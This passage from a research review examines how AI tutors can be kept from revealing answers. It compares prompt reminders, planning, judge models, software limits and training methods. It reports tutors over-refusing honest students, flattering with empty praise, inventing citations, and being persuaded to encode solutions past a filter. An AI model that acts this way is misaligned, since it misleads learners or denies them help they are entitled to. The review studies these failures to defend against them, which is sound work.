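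Compression probably doesn't explain gpt-oss's low score. OpenAI did the model's later training with most of its parameters already compressed to 4.25 bits each, so the model learned to follow instructions in that form.

Operators can also easily overlook the context length setting. Ollama lists a context window of 128,000 tokens for its small DeepSeek models, but that is the maximum, and the program may load a model with a much smaller window. The passages that the university tutor retrieved from the lecture slides could fill that smaller window within a few turns. Neither the university study nor CSTutorBench reports the window it used, but CSTutorBench is less likely to have exceeded it because each test contains only one student message.

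Long conversations pose an extra risk for Gemma 3. If the operator follows Google's advice and puts the no-answer rule in the first user message, a program may delete the rule when it shortens the conversation, even if it always keeps the system message.

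## What makes the rule hold better

The easiest way to make a tutor follow the no-answer rule is to change the text the model reads. Having the model plan its replies, or having a second model check them, takes more computing. Enforcing the rule with separate software also takes programming, and training the model takes data and expertise that few schools have.

### Reminders

The reminder that Katharakis and colleagues put before every student question ("Don't solve this for me") keeps the rule next to the latest question, however long the conversation gets. It also puts the rule in the student's own voice, so the student's message becomes a request for guidance that agrees with the system message. That could matter most for models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which tended to follow users over system messages in format tests. But if the student then adds "actually, just give me the answer", the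 message contradicts itself, and neither instruction has priority because both come from the user.

The size of the benefit is unknown because the team published no results for the same questions with and without the reminder. LLaMA 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 almost certainly had the reminder and still failed on about nine assignment questions in ten, so it is not enough for every model. Running the 29 assignment questions ten times with the reminder and ten times without it could detect a difference of about 12 percentage points or more, if the replies were independent.

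A chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone used a cruder form of repetition, sending its whole system message twice. Repetition adds little text, so the main drawback of a reminder is that it may also discourage full answers to questions about theory.

### Longer instructions and examples

Lane and Kageler tested all 11 models in CSTutorBench with two system messages, both of which told the tutor not to give away answers. The first had about 50 words of instructions, not counting reference material, and the second about 400. The longer one told the tutor to acknowledge what works, then guide the student to find the error instead of stating the fix. It also added facts about the robot simulation, common causes of bugs and stricter formatting rules.

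Ten of the 11 models improved with the new system message, by 6.6 to 16.2 percentage points and by 11.2 on average, while Qwen3-Coder lost 1.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain improvement in so many models, but Lane and Kageler wrote the message after seeing the models' mistakes on the 17 questions and then tested it on the same questions. They warn that the gains may partly reflect this.

These are also overall scores, with no separate figure for withholding answers. The hint score belongs to a group of four criteria that rose by 17.9% on average. That group also rewards a tutor for recognising a student's earlier attempts. The new message included an explicit instruction to do this, which could account for much of the rise. Even with the longer message, gpt-oss earned only one of the 16 hint points.

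The improvement with a longer message seems to contradict the CS50 team, which blamed its tutor's lapses on a long system message. The two findings could both be right if a few sentences on how to give a hint help a model apply the rule, while unrelated demands about tone and format make the rule harder to follow. Neither study tests this, and accuracy fell slightly in some of Lane and Kageler's models under the longer message.

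*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate score for withholding information. A simulated student works on a school word problem and on each turn acts out one of nine behaviours at random, such as getting stuck, changing the subject or giving a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges the tutor's reply against up to 12 teaching rules. The first rule forbids the tutor to reveal new information, which is stricter than a ban on giving the final answer.

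Five general-purpose models were tested with short and long instructions. The short version told the tutor to ask guiding questions and not to reveal solution steps directly, and the long version listed all 12 rules. The table shows the share of checks in which each model followed the first rule.

| Model | Short instructions | Long instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 74% |
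| GPT-5 | 49% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 39% |

The four larger models improved, but Qwen, the small one, fell by four points. Although that fall could easily be chance, there is no sign that spelling out the rule helped Qwen withhold information. The longer instructions did help it in other ways, and its average over all the rules rose from 55% to 60%.

GPT-5's gain is doubtful because the model returned empty replies in 265 of 650 turns with the long instructions, and an empty reply reveals no information. The judge was also right about this rule in only 77% of test cases with known answers, so the direction of each change is more trustworthy than the percentages.

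Sample conversations may help a small model more than extra rules. Shao and colleagues compared several remedies on 100 problems in each of five subjects, with a simulated student who kept asking directly for the answer. Averaged over the subjects, Qwen3-8B collapsed in 66% of dialogues when it had only instructions to tutor by asking questions, and in 47% when the prompt also contained examples of good Socratic tutoring. Their definition of collapse includes replies without a guiding question, so the examples may have worked partly by showing the expected format. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that changing the prompt alone can help a model of this size.

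### Planning and checking each reply

In their leakage study, Zhao and colleagues tried two defences that use extra computation on every turn. In the first, the tutor writes a short plan for guiding the student without disclosing the answer, then writes its reply in a separate field so that software can hide the plan. In the second, a judge model checks the tutor's draft for the answer. If it finds a leak, another model call rewrites the draft before the student sees it.

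The table shows the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer to the scripted student and to the more adaptable trained student.

| Student | Tutor | No defence | With planning | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 22% | 49% |
| Scripted | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 10% | 9% |
| Scripted | Qwen 2.5 32B | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Trained | Qwen 2.5 7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |
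| Trained | Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Trained | Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |

Against the trained student, both defences removed more than four-fifths of the leaks from Llama and the larger Qwen model. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the tutor that most needed help, planning removed only about half of the leaks and checking about a quarter. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the defences depend on how well the model can reason about its reply or repair a bad one.

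Qwen 2.5 7B's results also varied widely with the student and the task. With planning, it leaked the answer in 6% of conversations when another language model had written the requests in advance. Against the trained student, planning cut leakage from 88% to 10% on multiple-choice questions, but only from 88% to 41% on programming tasks.

The results may overstate how well checking works, because the same judge that triggers the rewrite also scores the conversation. If the judge misses a leak in a draft, the student sees the answer and the conversation may still count as clean. Planning doesn't have this problem, and with Qwen 2.5 7B it did better than checking in nearly every comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested the two defences separately, so their results don't show whether using both would help more.

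They also did not measure the quality of the hints, so a tutor that became uselessly vague would have scored well. Weak, indirect evidence suggests that this did not happen. With the simple student, which often solved the problem by following hints, the share of conversations in which the student stated the answer barely changed. For Qwen 2.5 7B it was 61% without a defence, 61% with planning and 66% with checking. The evidence is weak because the student may sometimes have copied the answer from its instructions.

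A checker also needs the correct answer to look for. An answer key provides this for a fixed set of problems. For a question that a student types in, the school would need a model to solve it first, and if that model gets it wrong, the checker could miss a reply that gives away the correct answer.

### Limits set by ordinary software

Pisan took the main decision away from the language model altogether. His August 2026 tutor, built for two university data-structures courses, has a ladder of eight levels of help:

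1. Encouragement, with no new content
2. A restatement of the problem
3. A pointer to the relevant concept or slide
4. A leading question about the next step
5. A description of the approach in words
6. A worked example on a different problem
7. Pseudocode with the key lines left blank
8. The full solution

Before each reply, an ordinary program sets the highest level of help the tutor may give. It uses the student's stored record and never reads their messages, so students cannot raise the limit by arguing. Students who have mastered less of the material get more help, but nobody gets the full solution unless the instructor allows it. The program adds the limit to the tutor's instructions for that turn, which works like a reminder that changes with the student's progress.

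Two checks follow. A filter removes text that looks like a solution in C++, the courses' programming language. It also looks for encoded code, because the tutor's logs showed that someone had persuaded the model to encode the answer. On risky turns, a judge model then compares the draft with the limit. The judge isn't given the student's message, so the student cannot manipulate it directly. A draft that fails is rewritten once, and if the rewrite fails the filter, the student receives a fixed message pointing to the course material. The checker in the leakage study had no such fallback message.

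Pisan tuned the tutor over several rounds with scripted students, some honest and some trying to extract code. The share of turns that stayed within the limit rose from about 77% in the first round to 100% in the last. The first-round figure had looked like 54% until he corrected a scoring error. Over the same period, the share of honest requests for which the judge demanded a rewrite fell from 43% to zero.

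The remaining failures became subtler as the obvious ones disappeared. Early on, the tutor gave out fragments of code, such as the first line of a function. Later it obeyed the ban on code but described the exact bug in prose. An instruction to base every claim about the course on retrieved material also backfired, because the tutor invented citations when the search found nothing relevant.

The perfect final scores come from very few cases. Each round had about two dozen turns, and Pisan adjusted the tutor in response to failures on those same turns. Even if the tutor had no failures in 24 turns on fresh material, its true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The test of honest requests was probably smaller. A failure rate of 43%, with two-thirds of the failures due to one cause and a third to another, fits three failures in seven turns. If so, the true rate could be as high as 35% even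 with no failures in the last round's seven turns.

The study also provides little evidence about small models. Pisan does not name the models, which ran through their providers' online services, and he describes the main one only as a capable production model. The main model's standing instructions are about 160,000 characters long, or perhaps 40,000 tokens, which is a lot for a model on a school's graphics card to process. The limit-setting program and the code filter would work the same way with a small model. But a tutor that broke the limit more often would trigger more rewrites, and more students would get the fixed message.

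This design takes a lot of work to build. The tutor's course map has 136 linked learning goals, and more than 500 automated tests check the software after every change. The design is also easier to apply to programming than to other subjects, because C++ code has a recognisable form, while the answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number that also appears in the question. Even in programming, the filter misses solutions written in plain prose, in another programming language or split across several blocks. Pisan relies on the judge model, and on a separate system that runs students' code, to make up for these gaps.

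### Training the model

#### Rewards for withholding

Training could make the model itself less likely to give answers. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to do this with Qwen 2.5 7B. The model tutored a student simulated by Llama 3.1 8B through 10,000 mathematics problems. It held eight conversations about each problem, and the training made replies like those in the higher-scoring conversations more likely.

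The score, or reward, for a conversation was

r = s + (p − 1) × λ

Here, s is the share of the student's attempts after the conversation that reach the right answer, and p is 1 if every verdict from the judge model is favorable and 0 otherwise. The judge model checks for both leaked answers and unhelpful tutoring. The penalty for a rejected conversation is set by λ.

Suppose λ is 0.75. A tutor that gives only hints earns a reward of 0.4 if the student then succeeds in 40% of attempts. A tutor that reveals the answer, so that the student always succeeds, earns only 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If λ were 0, revealing the answer would earn the full reward of 1.

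The table shows results on 500 new problems, with a different judge model from the one used in training. The last column gives the percentage-point increase in the student's success rate after the conversation.

| Tutor | Conversations with a leak | Increase in student success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no extra training | 29.3% | 11.3 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 |
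| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, no extra training | 61.0% | 38.7 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google's tutoring model) | 0.9% | 4.3 |

With λ at 0.75, training cut leaks by almost two-thirds and more than doubled the student's improvement. Few other remedies improved both withholding and helpfulness. The model also lost little of its general ability. A closely related version dropped by less than two percentage points on each of three standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

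The outcome is hard to control precisely, though. The version with λ = 1 leaked answers in 18.4% of conversations, even though raising λ from 0.75 should have reduced leaks further. The success rates also come from a simulated student answering the same problem right after the conversation, so they may not reflect lasting learning.

#### The same tutor under pressure

The advantage disappeared when Zhao and colleagues tested a tutor from this project, TutorRL-7B, with students who were trying to get the answer. With scripted requests, it leaked the answer in 75% of conversations, the same rate as the Qwen model it came from. With the trained student, TutorRL-7B leaked in 83% of conversations and the Qwen model in 82%. TutorRL-7B did take longer to leak with the trained student, averaging 8.7 turns compared with 6.3 for the Qwen model.

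The likely reason is that the simulated student in its training was trying to solve the problem, so the tutor learned to give hints to a cooperative student but had little practice refusing a persistent one. Against the trained student, making the original Qwen model plan its replies helped far more, cutting leakage to 38%. Switching to an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with no defence cut it to 34%.

Shao and colleagues found a larger benefit from the same training approach. A tutor trained this way collapsed in 37% of dialogues, compared with 66% for Qwen3-8B with instructions alone. Their student made only direct requests, whereas the students in the leakage study also used invented reasons and friendly persuasion, which may explain some of the difference. The two studies also define failure differently.

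#### Learning from good conversations

A simpler kind of training has the model imitate examples of good tutoring. There is little good evidence that this teaches a model to withhold answers. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B only on conversations that their judge had approved, it leaked the answer in 36% of conversations, more often than the untrained model. In SIT-Eval, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B tuned for Socratic tutoring scored 64% overall, against 55% for the ordinary version. But on the rule against revealing information, the two scored practically the same, at 44% and 43%.

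The content of the training examples seems to matter. In *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B in several ways to adjust its guidance to what the student had understood. Imitating finished replies made its teaching worse. Learning from pairs of better and worse replies helped, and imitating replies together with the reasoning behind them helped most. They scored the model on skills such as noticing errors and asking suitable questions, not on answer leakage, but the benefit of including reasoning is consistent with the success of planning in the leakage study.

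#### Training the model's internal states

Shao and colleagues also tried to act on changes inside the model before it collapses. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. In Qwen3-8B's middle layers, the hidden states began to resemble those of collapsed replies before the tutor collapsed.

In the first stage of training, the model imitates good tutoring replies. In the second, it learns from about 4,200 pairs, each with a good reply and a collapsed reply to the same conversation, with more weight on collapses that happen early. This stage also adds a penalty if the hidden states for good and collapsed replies become harder to tell apart than they were after the first stage.

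The resulting tutor collapsed in 29% of dialogues on average, the lowest rate in the comparison, and when it collapsed, it did so after more than nine turns. It still failed with almost a third of students, and the comparison tested no pressure other than direct requests. The method also depends heavily on which layers are trained. In a preliminary test, training four carefully chosen layers gave a collapse rate of 36%, while the same training applied to every layer gave 70.5%. A school would struggle to train a model of this kind itself, though it could use a finished one.

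### Side effects

#### Refusing too much

A tutor can stop leaking answers by becoming unhelpful. Shao and colleagues measured this as over-refusal, the share of dialogues in which the tutor was excessively defensive. The table gives averages over their five subjects. "Circuit breakers" is a method from safety research that disrupts a model's hidden states when they resemble those associated with forbidden content.

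| Remedy | Collapsed | Over-refused |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 66% | 7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 47% | 6% |
| Output filter with a second attempt | 43% | 10% |
| Circuit breakers | 46% | 17% |
| Reinforcement-learning tutor | 37% | 4% |
| Hidden-state training | 29% | 2% |

Examples and the filter prevented collapse about equally well, but the filter made over-refusal more common. Circuit breakers more than doubled the over-refusal rate, which suggests that methods for blocking dangerous content do not suit a tutor that must discuss a problem while withholding its answer. The two methods designed for tutoring did best at both preventing collapse and avoiding over-refusal.

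Over-refusal also depended on the student's strategy. In a separate mathematics test of Qwen3-8B with instructions only, it occurred in 13% of dialogues when the student applied emotional pressure and in 3 to 7% with other strategies. A tutor that refuses an upset student too often may drive that student to an ordinary chatbot with no such rule. Pisan designed his tutor with this risk in mind, so he counts a blocked honest question as a failure.

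#### Empty praise and generic questions

Some trained tutors follow the Socratic format without teaching well. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded the qualities of a good tutor. In their sample conversation about Pythagoras' theorem, the student claims that the theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle from two sides. The trained tutor replies "That's a great insight!" before asking about right-angled triangles, and opens its next reply with the same praise. In a separate conversation on the topic, the untrained model also praises the student, but it varies the wording and asks why the formula applies specifically to right-angled triangles. The experiment was small, but Tio and colleagues concluded that the training had made the replies worse.

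SocraticLM, a model trained on tutoring dialogues, has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues scored tutors from 0 to 1 on how clearly they signalled that a student's answer was wrong. SocraticLM scored 0.14, while the model it was based on scored 0.41. A tutor like this can leave a student believing a wrong answer even if it never reveals the right one.

In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) used GPT-5 to check tutors' replies for factual errors. By its judgment, 40% of TutorRL-7B's replies and 50% of SocraticLM's were free of errors. SocraticLM scored higher partly because it asked generic questions that made no claim about the student's work and so could not be wrong.

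Petukhova and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on tutoring dialogues, which raised its share of error-free replies from 12% to 43%. The share rose to 56% when the model's input also included whether the student's solution was correct. An answer key could provide that information without giving the model the answer, which it might reveal to the student.

#### Delay and computing cost

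Planning makes the student wait. On a slow machine that produces ten tokens a second, a 150-token plan adds 15 seconds before the reply starts to appear. At 50 tokens a second the delay is three seconds, which most students would probably accept. Checking also adds a delay, because the program has to wait for the whole draft and the verdict, and perhaps for a rewrite, before it can show the reply. Pisan's filter reduces this wait by holding back only blocks of code.

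The judge's size is a bigger obstacle for schools. Zhao and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters, which needs about 35 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, several times as much as the small tutor it checks. A smaller judge would need less memory but might miss leaked answers, since Phi-4 scored other models' tutoring generously in CSTutorBench. Sending drafts to a commercial judge would solve the memory problem, but student data would then leave the school.

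The extra text also reduces the number of students one machine can serve. If planning and rewriting triple the text the model produces for each reply, a graphics card that could handle 30 students at once will handle roughly ten. A trained tutor avoids this because its replies take no longer than the original model's, but the training has to be done before the tutor is used and repeated whenever the school wants to move to a newer model.
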